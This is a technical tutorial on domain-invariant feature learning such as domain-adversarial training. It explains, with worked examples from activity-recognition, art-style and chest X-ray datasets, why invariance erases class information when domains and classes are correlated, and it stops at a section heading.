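# Domain-invariant feature learning when domain labels correlate with class labels

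## What domain-invariant training does and what it assumes

Domain-invariant feature learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training classifiers that are meant to keep working when their data comes from a different source, such as a new hospital, camera, phone user or drawing style. Researchers call this source the domain. A classifier usually computes an internal representation of each input before it makes a prediction, and domain-invariant methods train it to leave out of that representation any information that identifies the domain. The reasoning is that if a prediction doesn't depend on anything specific to one hospital, it should stay accurate at the next.

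Domain-invariant training can remove useful features when some classes (the labels the model has to predict) are more common in some domains than in others. Suppose pneumonia is far more common among one hospital's patients than another's. Signs of pneumonia in an X-ray are then also evidence of which hospital took it, so a method that removes evidence of the hospital will tend to remove signs of pneumonia too.

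### Domains, classes and features in a phone dataset

*Activity Recognition using Cell Phone Accelerometers* (Kwapisz, Weiss and Moore, 2010) describes a small dataset that illustrates all the parts of this setup. Twenty-nine volunteers carried an Android phone in a front trouser pocket while they walked, jogged, went up and down stairs, sat and stood. The phone recorded acceleration along three axes 20 times a second, and the researchers divided the recordings into 4,526 ten-second windows. The dataset and its later extensions are called WISDM, after the project.

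Each window is an input x, its activity is the class y, and the volunteer who carried the phone is the domain d. Kwapisz and colleagues summarized each window with 43 hand-designed numbers, such as the average time between peaks in the signal. A neural network instead learns which numbers to compute. Its first part, the encoder, turns x into a list of numbers h, called the features. Its second part, the class predictor, turns h into a probability for each of the six activities.

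People walk differently, and a network can easily learn the gait of its training users. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, cite earlier studies in which performance fell by up to about 40% on unseen users or datasets. They say the usual random split into training and test data often hides this drop because both sets come from the same distribution. They also measured how easily a simple classifier could identify which dataset or body position a recording came from, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The average was 0.81 for pairs of phone datasets and 0.91 for pairs of body positions with the same people and device.

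Researchers partly choose what counts as a domain. Napoli and Borin treat the WISDM dataset as one of six domains, while other researchers using the same data treat each user as a separate domain. This choice determines which differences the training is meant to remove.

### Adaptation and generalization

Domain adaptation and domain generalization differ in the data available during training. In adaptation, the developer has data, typically unlabelled, from the target domain, where the model will be used. For example, a new phone user might record a day of movement before the developer retrains the model. In generalization, the developer has labelled data from several source domains but no target data yet, and ships the model to users about whom nothing is known. Napoli and Borin point out that this can work only if the new domain shares some structure with the source domains.

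Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, argue that generalization is the harder and more valuable problem, because target data may be too scarce to collect. They built PACS, a generalization benchmark that researchers still use. It contains 9,991 images of seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person) in four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. In the usual test, a model trains on three styles and classifies images in the fourth.

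### One step of domain-adversarial training

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015) presents the best-known domain-invariant method, DANN. It adds a domain discriminator, a classifier that predicts d from the features h, to the encoder and class predictor. The discriminator learns to predict d accurately, while the encoder learns features that make those predictions fail.

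Take a single jogging window from one of the 29 WISDM users. The encoder computes h. Say the class predictor gives jogging a probability of 0.8. The class loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, here −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Say the discriminator gives the right user a probability of 0.5, for a domain loss of 0.69. The training objective is the class loss minus γ times the domain loss,

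$$L_y - \gamma L_d,$$

where γ, the invariance weight, sets how much defeating the discriminator counts against predicting the class. (Many papers write λ.) With γ = 0.1 the objective comes to 0.22 − 0.07 = 0.15.

The encoder and the class predictor adjust their parameters to make this number smaller. If the encoder changes h so that the discriminator can do no better than assign equal probability to all 29 users, the domain loss rises to ln 29, about 3.37, and the objective drops to −0.11, although the prediction of jogging has not improved. The encoder could temporarily push the domain loss higher by making the discriminator confidently wrong, but the discriminator keeps training and would soon reverse its guesses. If training converges, the features contain nothing the discriminator can use to identify the user.

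In terms of gradients (the direction in which a small change of each parameter raises a loss), one step with learning rate μ makes three updates:

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \gamma\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right), \qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\gamma\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_d}.$$

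Here θ_f, θ_y and θ_d are the parameters of the encoder, the class predictor and the discriminator. Only the minus sign inside the bracket differs from ordinary training. Ganin and colleagues note that with a plus sign, the encoder would learn features that make the domains easier for the discriminator to tell apart.

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator implements the minus sign in standard software. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass, so a single ordinary backward pass updates all three components. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the first version of the method, multiplies by −λ instead. The weight λ then reduces only the gradient that reaches the encoder, not the discriminator's own updates.

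Ganin and colleagues designed DANN for domain adaptation, where the discriminator separates source examples from target examples. Target examples have no class labels, so they contribute only to the domain loss. In domain generalization, the discriminator separates the source domains from one another, and every example contributes to both the domain loss and the classification loss. In both settings, the developer discards the discriminator after training.

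When the invariance weight γ is 0, the method reduces to standard training. Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026) use DANN as a baseline in *Discriminator-Free Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Classification*. They follow Ganin and colleagues in raising the weight gradually from 0 to 1, since the discriminator's signal is mostly noise early in training. They list sensitivity to this schedule among the method's weaknesses, along with gradients that vanish once the domains are easy to separate. Too much weight can ruin a model. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a sweep of a related penalty on PACS gave the best target accuracy at a weight of 0.01 and a collapse at 10.

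Other methods pursue the same goal without a discriminator. They compute a statistic of the features separately in each domain and add the difference between domains to the class loss as a penalty. CORAL (correlation alignment) compares covariances, which measure how strongly each pair of features varies together. Kaloga and Kodrasi observe that covariance matching misses any difference that does not show up in the covariances. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) passes the features through a kernel, which in effect computes a very large set of derived quantities, and compares their averages. With a suitable kernel, the difference is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Both penalties compare domains two at a time, which for 29 users means 406 pairs. Like DANN, both methods aim for marginal invariance, meaning that the features have the same distribution in every domain when all classes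 are pooled, so what follows about DANN's assumption also applies to them.

### Entropy and mutual information

To say when marginal invariance is harmless, one needs a measure of how much one label reveals about another. Entropy measures uncertainty:

$$H(d) = -\sum_{d} p(d)\log_2 p(d).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, while a toss of a two-headed coin has zero entropy because the outcome is certain.

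Now suppose a drawer holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone takes out a coin at random and tosses it. Let d be the coin and y the face that lands up. Before the toss, the uncertainty about the coin is H(d) = 1 bit. Tails comes up a quarter of the time and proves that the coin is fair, which leaves 0 bits. Heads comes up three quarters of the time and makes the two-headed coin twice as likely as the fair one, which leaves 0.92 bits. The average of what remains is the conditional entropy,

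$$H(d|y) = \sum_{y} p(y)\,H(d|y=y) = \tfrac14\cdot 0 + \tfrac34\cdot 0.92 \approx 0.69 \text{ bits}.$$

Mutual information is the uncertainty that the toss removed:

$$I(d;y) = H(d) - H(d|y) \approx 0.31 \text{ bits}.$$

Mutual information is symmetric, so learning which coin was drawn removes the same 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the face as seeing the face removes about the coin. It is zero exactly when the coin and the face are independent, as they would be if the drawer held two fair coins. In domain-invariant training, the coin corresponds to a domain and the face to a class, so the two-headed coin is a domain in which one class never occurs.

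The DANN objective translates into these terms. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, showed that if the discriminator and the class predictor are as good as they can be for a given encoder, their average losses equal the conditional entropies H(d|h) and H(y|h). What remains for the encoder is to minimize

$$H(y|h) - \gamma H(d|h).$$

The features h should leave as little uncertainty as possible about the class and as much as possible about the domain d. The uncertainty about the domain, H(d|h), cannot exceed H(d), and it reaches H(d) only when the features reveal nothing about the domain, which is marginal invariance.

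### The unstated assumption

Suppose that domain and class are independent, so that every WISDM user jogs, sits and climbs stairs in the same proportions. Suppose also that a window of sensor data always suffices to determine the activity. Then a set of features h that encodes only the activity is ideal. It leaves no uncertainty about the class, so H(y|h) = 0, and it reveals nothing about the user, so H(d|h) = H(d). Both terms reach their best values together, so the features can be invariant without losing any information about the class.

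Xie and colleagues call this a win-win equilibrium and note that the solution is the same for every γ if the network has enough capacity. In one experiment with this structure, they trained a network to identify 38 people from photographs under five lighting conditions, with one training image for each combination of person and lighting. Lighting is therefore independent of identity in the training images, so a network can safely discard it.

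If the classes are unevenly spread over the domains, the objective penalizes the same ideal feature. With h equal to the activity, H(d|h) equals H(d|y), which is now smaller than H(d), so the feature carries domain information just by identifying the class. In *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019) pointed out that invariant feature learning implicitly assumes that domain and class are independent, and argued that many real datasets violate this assumption. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) splits the gap between domains into a difference in class proportions and a difference in how each class looks, and finds that the difference in class proportions alone can cause significant losses even when the features are invariant.

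### How domain and class come to depend on each other

WISDM violates the assumption. In the counts that Kwapisz and colleagues published, three of the 29 volunteers have no jogging at all, though jogging makes up 29% of the data. Six have neither sitting nor standing. Akuzawa and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to unathletic users who avoided strenuous activities, and partly to the researchers adding sitting and standing after the study had begun, so that some early volunteers never recorded them. Unfitness cannot explain every gap, since the two volunteers with no stairs on record jogged for longer than average. Kwapisz and colleagues mention limits on volunteers' time as well as physical limits. Because a jogging window rules out three users, an encoder that hides the user completely has to lose some of the evidence of jogging. Information about the user can also help to predict the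 activity. Akuzawa and colleagues remark that someone who knew a WISDM user was young would reasonably put a higher probability on jogging.

In PACS the dependence comes from how the images were gathered. Li and colleagues took the photographs from Caltech256, Sketchy and Google Images, the paintings and cartoons from Google Images, and the sketches from Sketchy and TU-Berlin. Nothing in this process ensured that the styles had the same mix of subjects or the same number of images. *Using Diffusion Models as Generative Replay in Continual Federated Learning* (2024) reports 1,670 photos, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. People are much more common among the photos than among the sketches. Akuzawa and colleagues suggest that photographs of people are easier to obtain than photographs of animals, and that the reverse is true for sketches. A feature that responds to human figures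 therefore also helps to identify the style.

Hospitals differ in whom they treat, so the dependence between hospital and diagnosis can be very strong. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and 1.0% of those from the Indiana network. Ranking all Mount Sinai patients above all National Institutes of Health patients, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two sites combined. This means that a random patient with pneumonia ranked above a random patient without it about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. Neural networks also identified the hospital correctly from the image for more than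 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sites.

A network trained in the standard way exploits the correlation between domain and class. Zech and colleagues built training sets in which one site had roughly ten times the pneumonia rate of the other. Networks trained on these sets did better on new images from the same two sites than networks trained on sets with equal rates, but the advantage did not carry over to images from Indiana. Even a single machine can create such a correlation. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* raises the possibility that an X-ray machine stands in a ward reserved for COVID-19 patients, so that its signature in the image reveals the diagnosis.

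These hospital data are a good reason to want invariance, but they also show why marginal invariance is too strong a requirement. If the features have the same distribution at both sites, any predictor that uses only those features will flag the same share of patients at each site, whether the true rate there is 34% or 1%.

Xie and colleagues gave an early account of the conflict. Besides the win-win case, they described a competing equilibrium, in which the attribute to be hidden helps to predict the class. For example, a lender may want fair predictions that do not depend on age or gender, although both correlate with savings and credit in the data. The two entropies then cannot both reach their best values, and γ determines which one is compromised. Their experiments showed little sign of this conflict. On a census dataset, with age as the attribute to hide, their model predicted savings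 with an accuracy of 0.844, against 0.813 and 0.823 for two earlier methods, while a simple classifier could recover age from the features no better than by always guessing the most common value. These results are compatible with the theory, which predicts a conflict but not its size. They offered no remedy beyond the choice of γ, and Akuzawa and colleagues, who took up the analysis two years later, judged careful tuning of that weight too slow and impractical.

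## Measuring how strongly domain and class depend on each other

How serious this conflict is depends first on how strongly a dataset's domains and classes are related. A developer can measure that before training, using only the domain and class labels.

An invented example, which later sections also use, has two clinics, A and B, that supply equal numbers of patients. In clinic A 90% of the patients are ill, and in clinic B 10% are. With 100 patients from each, the counts are:

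| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clinic B | 10 | 90 | 100 |

### The table of counts and its empty cells

The first check is to make the same table for the real data, with a row for each domain and a column for each class. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) gives such counts for four collections of tissue slides, each drawn from two medical centres. In the lung cancer collection, one centre contributed 84 slides of adenocarcinoma and 50 of squamous cell carcinoma, and the other contributed 91 and 41. Adenocarcinoma makes up 63% of the slides from the first centre and 69% from the second. A calculation below suggests that this small gap is due to chance.

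The next step is to look for empty cells. A cell can be empty because the combination never occurs, because nobody recorded it, or because the sample is small. If a condition affects 10% of patients and a clinic contributes 30 of them, there is a 4% chance that none has the condition. With 300 patients, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Some cells in WISDM, as noted earlier, are empty because nobody recorded the activity.

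Empty cells need a separate check because summary measures can be low even when a cell is empty. Suppose 2% of clinic A's patients have a rare disease and none of clinic B's do. A patient with the disease must come from clinic A, yet the mutual information between clinic and disease is only 0.010 bits because so few patients have it.

### Three summary measures

The mutual information I(d;y) measures the dependence across the whole table. In the two-clinic example, the uncertainty about a patient's clinic is H(d) = 1 bit before the diagnosis is known. An ill patient comes from clinic A with probability 0.9 and from clinic B with probability 0.1, which leaves 0.469 bits. A healthy patient leaves the same amount, with the clinics swapped. So

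$$I(d;y) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits},$$

and the diagnosis removes about half of the uncertainty about the clinic. The value can never exceed H(d) or H(y), whichever is smaller, so the maximum here is 1 bit.

A second measure is how often someone who knew only the class would guess the domain correctly. The best strategy is to name, for each class, the domain that supplies most of its examples, which gives an accuracy of

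$$\sum_y \max_d\, p(d,y).$$

For the two clinics, guessing the clinic from the diagnosis has an accuracy of 0.45 + 0.45, or 90%, compared with 50% without the diagnosis. The baseline is needed because, if clinic A supplied nine times as many patients as clinic B, the diagnosis would still allow 90% accuracy, but so would guessing clinic A every time. The accuracy figure is also useful after training, because a domain discriminator could reach it using features that contained only the class.

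The third measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the class proportions of two domains. With p_A and p_B for the proportions in the two clinics, it is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies:

$$D_{JS}(p_A, p_B) = H\!\left(\frac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_A)+H(p_B)}{2}.$$

Averaged equally over the two clinics, half of the patients are ill, so the class label has an entropy of 1 bit. Within each clinic, its entropy is 0.469 bits. The divergence is therefore 0.531 bits, the same as I(d;y). The two are always equal when there are two domains of equal size. If clinic A supplied nine times as many patients as the other, I(d;y) would fall to 0.211 bits because a patient's clinic would already be fairly predictable without the class label. The divergence would stay at 0.531 bits because the proportion of ill patients within each clinic would not change.

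This makes the divergence better for comparing a source domain with a target domain, because the number of examples collected from each is often arbitrary. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses it to derive a lower bound on the joint error (the sum of the source and target error rates) of any classifier with invariant features. Without target labels, a developer must first estimate the target's class proportions. With several source domains, the divergence is worth computing for every pair, since one unusual domain may account for most of the dependence.

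Some papers instead report Cramér's V, which rescales the table's chi-square statistic to run from 0 (independence) to 1 (the strongest possible association). For the two clinics, V is 0.8. Carretero and colleagues built training sets of a fixed size with a V between centre and diagnosis of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They tested on slides with a V of 0, and the accuracy of classifiers trained in the standard way generally fell as the training V rose.

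### Three patterns of dependence

The right treatment depends on the pattern of the dependence as well as its strength. The two-clinic example shows the mildest pattern, in which class proportions differ but every cell in the table of counts is filled. Because each clinic has both ill and healthy patients, a developer can compare the two clinics' images for the same diagnosis. If images of ill patients look alike in both clinics, and images of healthy patients do too, the difference between the clinics is pure label shift. The table of counts can't show whether this is true, because it contains no information about the images.

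Under complete confounding, a class occurs in only one domain. If every ill patient came from clinic A and every healthy patient from clinic B, I(d;y) would reach its maximum of 1 bit, and nothing in the data would distinguish a sign of illness from a quirk of clinic A's scanner. Weighting patients differently would not help, because the data would contain no ill patients from clinic B. Confounding can also affect only some classes. If 90% of clinic A's patients were ill and none of clinic B's were, I(d;y) would be 0.758 bits, and only the healthy patients would allow a comparison between the clinics.

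In the remaining pattern, the class proportions are equal in every domain, so I(d;y) is zero. The problem is a spurious attribute, such as an image's background, whose link to the class varies between domains. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) includes two image datasets set up in this way. One uses photographs from the NICO collection, and the task is to tell animals from vehicles. Both training domains contain 820 animals and 820 vehicles. In the first, 98% of the animals are in a forest or on grass and 98% of the vehicles are on snow or a beach. In the second, both figures are 95%. In the test domain, only 10% of the animals are in a forest or on grass, so a model that relies on the background will usually be wrong.

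Their other dataset, made from the CelebA collection of celebrity faces, has hair colour as the class and gender as the spurious attribute. Each training domain has 12,133 people with blond hair and 12,133 without. Men make up 3.8% of the blond people in one domain and 7.6% in the other. Adding gender to the table of counts reveals the problem when each domain is examined separately. Gender and hair colour share 0.77 bits of information in the first domain and 0.61 bits in the second. Once hair colour is known, gender adds only 0.005 bits of information about the domain, so a developer who looked only for differences between the training domains could miss the problem.

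Such a table requires attribute labels. Ye and colleagues proposed correlation shift, a measure that works without them. They train a network to tell the training environment from the test environment using both the image and its class, with the classes balanced so that the network can't rely on class proportions. They then estimate how differently the network's features predict the class in the two environments, counting only features that occur in both. On a scale from 0 to 1, their estimates were 0.29 for CelebA, 0.24 for NICO and 0.00 for PACS, even though style and subject do depend on each other in PACS. Correlation shift and I(d;y) therefore detect different problems. Because correlation shift needs labelled test data, it is better suited to studying benchmarks than to preparing a model for an unknown hospital.

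### Why small samples exaggerate the dependence

These calculations are exact for the examples in the table. They are only estimates when used to describe the clinics' patients in general, for instance to predict whether next year's data will show the same dependence. The estimate of I(d;y) is too high on average, especially in small samples.

If half of the patients in each clinic are ill, the true mutual information is zero. But a developer who samples ten patients from each might well find six ill in clinic A and four in clinic B, which gives an estimate of 0.029 bits. Finding four in clinic A and six in clinic B would give the same estimate. As *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains, mutual information cannot be negative, so when the true value is zero, chance fluctuations can only raise the estimate.

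Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of this bias by writing the mutual information as H(d) + H(y) − H(d,y). An entropy estimated from N observations in k categories comes out too low by about (k − 1)/(2N) nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). With r domains and s classes, the joint entropy H(d,y) has rs categories and so the largest error, and it enters with a minus sign. The bias of the estimate is therefore about

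$$\frac{-(r-1)-(s-1)+(rs-1)}{2N} = \frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2N} \text{ nats}.$$

For two clinics and two diagnoses, this is 1/(2N). With 20 patients it is 0.025 nats, or 0.036 bits. With 200 patients it is 0.0036 bits, which is negligible next to 0.531. For the lung cancer slides, the estimate from the 266 counts is 0.0031 bits, and the formula predicts 0.0027 bits from chance alone. If domain and class are independent, 2N times the estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. For a 2-by-2 table, the value must exceed 3.84 to reject independence at the 5% level. The value for the slides is 1.16, so the test does not reject independence.

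The obvious correction is to subtract the bias. Bâ recommends this for samples of up to 200 and considers it optional from 500, based on simulations with tables of at most 12 cells. Those thresholds don't apply to bigger tables. With 36 users and six activities, the formula still gives a bias of 0.25 bits at 500 observations. The estimate also remains imprecise after the correction. Steck (2012), in *Ranking by Dependence*, gives the standard deviation under independence, which is 0.051 bits for 20 patients in a 2-by-2 table, more than the bias itself.

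The formula becomes unreliable when there are many cells relative to the number of observations. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports corrected values as low as −3.2 bits in such cases, although mutual information cannot be negative. The uncorrected estimates there varied least between repeated runs where their bias was largest, so stable results do not show that an estimate is accurate. The formula also assumes that every combination occurs in the data. When some are missing, Steck recommends using a smaller, effective number of degrees of freedom. But counting only the combinations observed so far can understate how many are possible, a problem that *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) describes for neural recordings.

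Shuffling estimates how much chance contributes to I(d;y) without using the formula. The developer randomly reassigns the class labels, which destroys any real dependence, then recomputes I(d;y) and averages it over many shuffles. In *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, neuroscientists subtracted the average of 100 shuffles from their estimate and found that the result is slightly too low when the true dependence is strong.

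### Repeated measurements of one person

The formula and the simple shuffle both assume that observations are independent, but many datasets contain several from each person. Suppose the two clinics together provide ten scans of each of 20 patients. The table then has 200 entries, but each patient's ten scans have the same diagnosis, so its proportions are the same as in a table of 20 patients. The true bias is 0.036 bits, ten times what the formula gives for 200 observations. The significance test is also wrong, because it multiplies the estimate by a sample size that is ten times too large. Counting patients instead of scans corrects this, as does shuffling the diagnoses between whole patients so that each patient's scans stay together.

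Sensor data have the same problem more severely, because a five-minute jog cut into three-second windows produces 100 entries with the same user and activity. When each user is a domain, counting users can't solve the problem, and separate recordings are the best available unit to count.

### Published values

Few papers report I(d;y). Akuzawa and colleagues report it for several datasets, each time computing it only on the source domains, after setting aside the target. In one dataset of handwritten digits, each domain is a rotation angle, and they created a dependence by making the digits 0 to 4 rarer at some angles than at others. They report 0.026 for this dataset with the unrotated images as the target. They don't state a unit, but their published counts give 0.026 in bits and 0.018 in nats, so their reported values are evidently in bits.

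| Dataset | Domain | Class | I(d;y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-clinic example | clinic | diagnosis | 0.531 |
| Rotated digits, first version | rotation angle | digit | 0.017 to 0.037 |
| PACS | drawing style | subject | 0.023 to 0.131 |
| IEMOCAP (recorded speech) | speaker | emotion | 0.005 to 0.120 |
| WISDM | phone user | activity | 0.181 |

The PACS values depend heavily on which style is the target. When sketches are the target, I(d;y) across the other three styles is only 0.023, but it is at least 0.102 whenever sketches are among the sources. Most of the dependence in PACS therefore comes from the sketches' unusual mix of classes. The WISDM figure is harder to interpret because its 18,210 windows come from only 36 people. The bias would be about 0.007 bits if all the windows were independent, but it could be far larger.

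Real hospitals can also differ a great deal, though less than the clinics in the two-clinic example. Pneumonia is nearly thirty times as common in the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital as in those from the National Institutes of Health (34.2% versus 1.2%), yet the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sites' diagnosis distributions is only 0.16 bits. With equal numbers of images from each site, one could guess the site correctly from the diagnosis alone 66.5% of the time.

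*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports values between 0.019 and 0.412 for eight tabular datasets with outcomes such as hospital readmission and food-stamp receipt, again without a unit. For seven of the datasets, it also reports values of about 2 for the information that domain and outcome share once the other variables are known. That quantity cannot exceed 1 bit (0.69 nats) for a yes-or-no outcome, so the estimation method was unreliable for at least some of the results, and the first set of values needs caution too.

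## How the training objective comes to erase class information

Features that identify the class carry at least as much information about the domain as the class label does, which is 0.531 bits in the two-clinic example. Domain-adversarial training penalizes this information like any other information about the domain. When every domain has class labels, one can calculate exactly when the penalty makes it worthwhile to give up information about the class.

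### From two losses to two entropies

The first step is to replace the discriminator and the class predictor by the best possible ones. Fix the encoder, and take all the examples that share one feature value h. A fraction p(d|h) of them comes from each domain d, and the discriminator gives each domain a probability q(d|h). Its average loss on these examples is

$$-\sum_d p(d|h)\log_2 q(d|h) = -\sum_d p(d|h)\log_2 p(d|h) + \sum_d p(d|h)\log_2\frac{p(d|h)}{q(d|h)}.$$

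The first sum on the right is the entropy of the domain among these examples, which the discriminator can't change. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true fractions and the discriminator's probabilities. It is never negative and is zero only if the two agree. Suppose 90% of the examples with some feature value come from clinic A. A discriminator that gives clinic A a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.469 bits. A probability of 0.5 would raise the loss to 1 bit, and 0.99 would raise it to 0.68 bits.

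The best discriminator's loss, averaged over all feature values, is therefore H(d|h). By the same argument, the best class predictor's average loss is H(y|h), and *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) derives it this way. Substituting both into the training objective gives the encoder's objective stated earlier, H(y|h) − γH(d|h).

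Xie and colleagues derived this result for an encoder that takes both the input x and the domain label. Akuzawa and colleagues restated it for an encoder that takes only x, which suits domain generalization better because a new domain's label does not appear in training.

### Three theorems about the trade-off

Each term has its own best value. The domain term is best when H(d|h) = H(d), which is perfect invariance. The class term is best when H(y|h) = H(y|x), because features computed from x cannot contain more information about the class than x does. Akuzawa and colleagues call this optimal accuracy. H(y|x) is the uncertainty about the class that remains when the whole input is known, for instance because an image is ambiguous or some labels are wrong.

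All three of their theorems follow from one chain of inequalities:

$$H(d|h) \;\le\; H(d,y|h) \;=\; H(y|h) + H(d|h,y) \;\le\; H(y|h) + H(d|y).$$

The first step holds because the uncertainty about two unknowns together is at least the uncertainty about one of them. The equality holds by the chain rule, since the uncertainty about both labels is the uncertainty about the class plus the uncertainty about the domain that remains once the class is known. The last step holds because, once the class is known, also knowing the features can't increase the average uncertainty about the domain.

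Now suppose that one encoder achieves perfect invariance and optimal accuracy together. Putting H(d) on the left of the chain and H(y|x) in place of H(y|h) on the right gives

$$H(d) \le H(y|x) + H(d|y), \qquad\text{or}\qquad I(d;y) \le H(y|x).$$

If I(d;y) is greater than H(y|x), this is a contradiction, so no encoder can have both properties. This is the second theorem, and the first is the special case in which the input always determines the class. In that case H(y|x) = 0, so no such encoder exists if domain and class are dependent, however weakly.

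The third theorem gives the most invariance an encoder can have without losing accuracy. Suppose again that the input determines the class and that the features preserve it, so that H(y|h) = 0. The chain then reduces to

$$H(d|h) \le H(d|y).$$

Akuzawa and colleagues prove only this upper limit. An encoder can reach it by using the class itself as the features, h = y, which is possible because the input determines the class. H(d|h) then equals H(d|y). Zhao and colleagues use this encoder to complete their version of the result. Akuzawa and colleagues built a training method around the value H(d|y), which they regard as a worst-case guarantee. If H(y|x) is above zero, the chain allows a higher H(d|h), but a developer doesn't know how much higher.

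### Removable and unremovable domain information

The chain rule for mutual information shows where the limit comes from. The information that features and class together carry about the domain can be split in two ways:

$$I(d;y) + I(h;d|y) \;=\; I(h;d) + I(d;y|h).$$

If the features determine the class, the last term is zero, because the class adds nothing to what the features already reveal. This leaves

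$$I(h;d) = I(d;y) + I(h;d|y).$$

The term I(d;y) depends only on the table of counts. The term I(h;d|y) measures how well the features distinguish the domains within a single class, and an encoder can bring it to zero without losing any information about the class. Suppose each clinic has its own make of scanner, and the features record both the diagnosis and the make. The features then identify the clinic completely, so I(h;d) is 1 bit. Dropping the make from the features removes 0.469 bits. The other 0.531 bits remain because the diagnosis itself carries that much information about the clinic.

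The objective penalizes both parts equally. Since H(d|h) = H(d) − I(h;d), the domain term adds a penalty of γ for every bit of I(h;d). Some newer methods penalize only the removable part. *Domain-Adaptive Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Image Classification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies images sent over a wireless link and trains a separate discriminator for each class to reduce I(h;d|y). The paper assumes that both domains have the same class proportions, so I(d;y) is zero in its derivation.

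The same identity gives the price of going further. If I(h;d) is to fall below I(d;y), the term I(d;y|h) has to rise above zero, and it can never exceed H(y|h). So every bit of domain information removed beyond the removable part costs at least one bit of uncertainty about the class. In terms of the objective, leaving out the constant γH(d),

$$H(y|h) + \gamma I(h;d) \;\ge\; \gamma I(d;y) + (1-\gamma)H(y|h).$$

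When the invariance weight γ is 1 or less, the right-hand side is smallest at H(y|h) = 0, and features that encode only the class reach that minimum. So with clean labels and ideal classifiers, erasing class information does not improve the objective unless γ exceeds 1. The example of the two clinics shows what can happen when γ is above 1.

### The two clinics

Suppose an image always reveals the patient's diagnosis and, through the scanner, the clinic. Features that encode only the diagnosis determine the class, but they still let the discriminator identify the clinic 90% of the time. A developer who expected an invariant encoder to reduce the discriminator's accuracy to 50% might conclude that training had failed, although no features that preserve the diagnosis could reduce it below 90%.

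Fully invariant features must look the same in both clinics. With 100 patients from each clinic, an encoder can achieve this with three codes:

| | "Ill" code | Ambiguous code | "Healthy" code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 10 ill | 80 ill | 10 healthy |
| Clinic B | 10 ill | 80 healthy | 10 healthy |

Each clinic has 10 patients with the first code, 80 with the second and 10 with the third, so the code gives no information about the clinic. But the second code is ambiguous. Half of the patients who have it are ill, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about each of them. They make up 80% of all patients, so H(y|h) is 0.8 bits. The best possible accuracy is 60%, because the predictor is right about the 20% of patients with a clear code and about half of the rest.

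No other fully invariant features do better. Take any feature value, and let a be the share of ill patients among those from clinic A who have it, and b the share among those from clinic B. Under invariance half of the patients with this value come from each clinic, so the overall share of ill patients is (a + b)/2. The entropy of a diagnosis with that probability is at least |a − b| bits. Averaged over all feature values, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, so the average of |a − b| is at least 0.8. The chain of inequalities used for the three theorems guarantees only 0.531 bits, which is correct but too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues proved the general result for two classes and two domains. The smallest uncertainty that full invariance allows is

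$$|p(\text{ill}|A) - p(\text{ill}|B)| \cdot H(d).$$

The factor H(d) makes the loss largest when the domains are equal in size. If clinic A supplied nine times as many patients as clinic B, the minimum would be only 0.375 bits, because an encoder could give up accuracy at the smaller clinic.

A predictor that uses invariant features calls the same share r of patients ill at both clinics. Its error rate is at least |0.9 − r| at clinic A, where 90% are ill, and at least |r − 0.1| at clinic B, where 10% are. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.8, whatever r is and whatever the sizes of the clinics. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, with invariant features, the error rates for any two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' class proportions. They were studying fairness, where the groups might be men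 and women.

The limit is severe for real hospitals too. The pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health differ by 33 percentage points. With equal numbers of X-rays from each, a predictor with fully invariant features would be wrong at least 16.5% of the time, compared with 17.7% for declaring every patient free of pneumonia.

### When erasing the diagnosis lowers the objective

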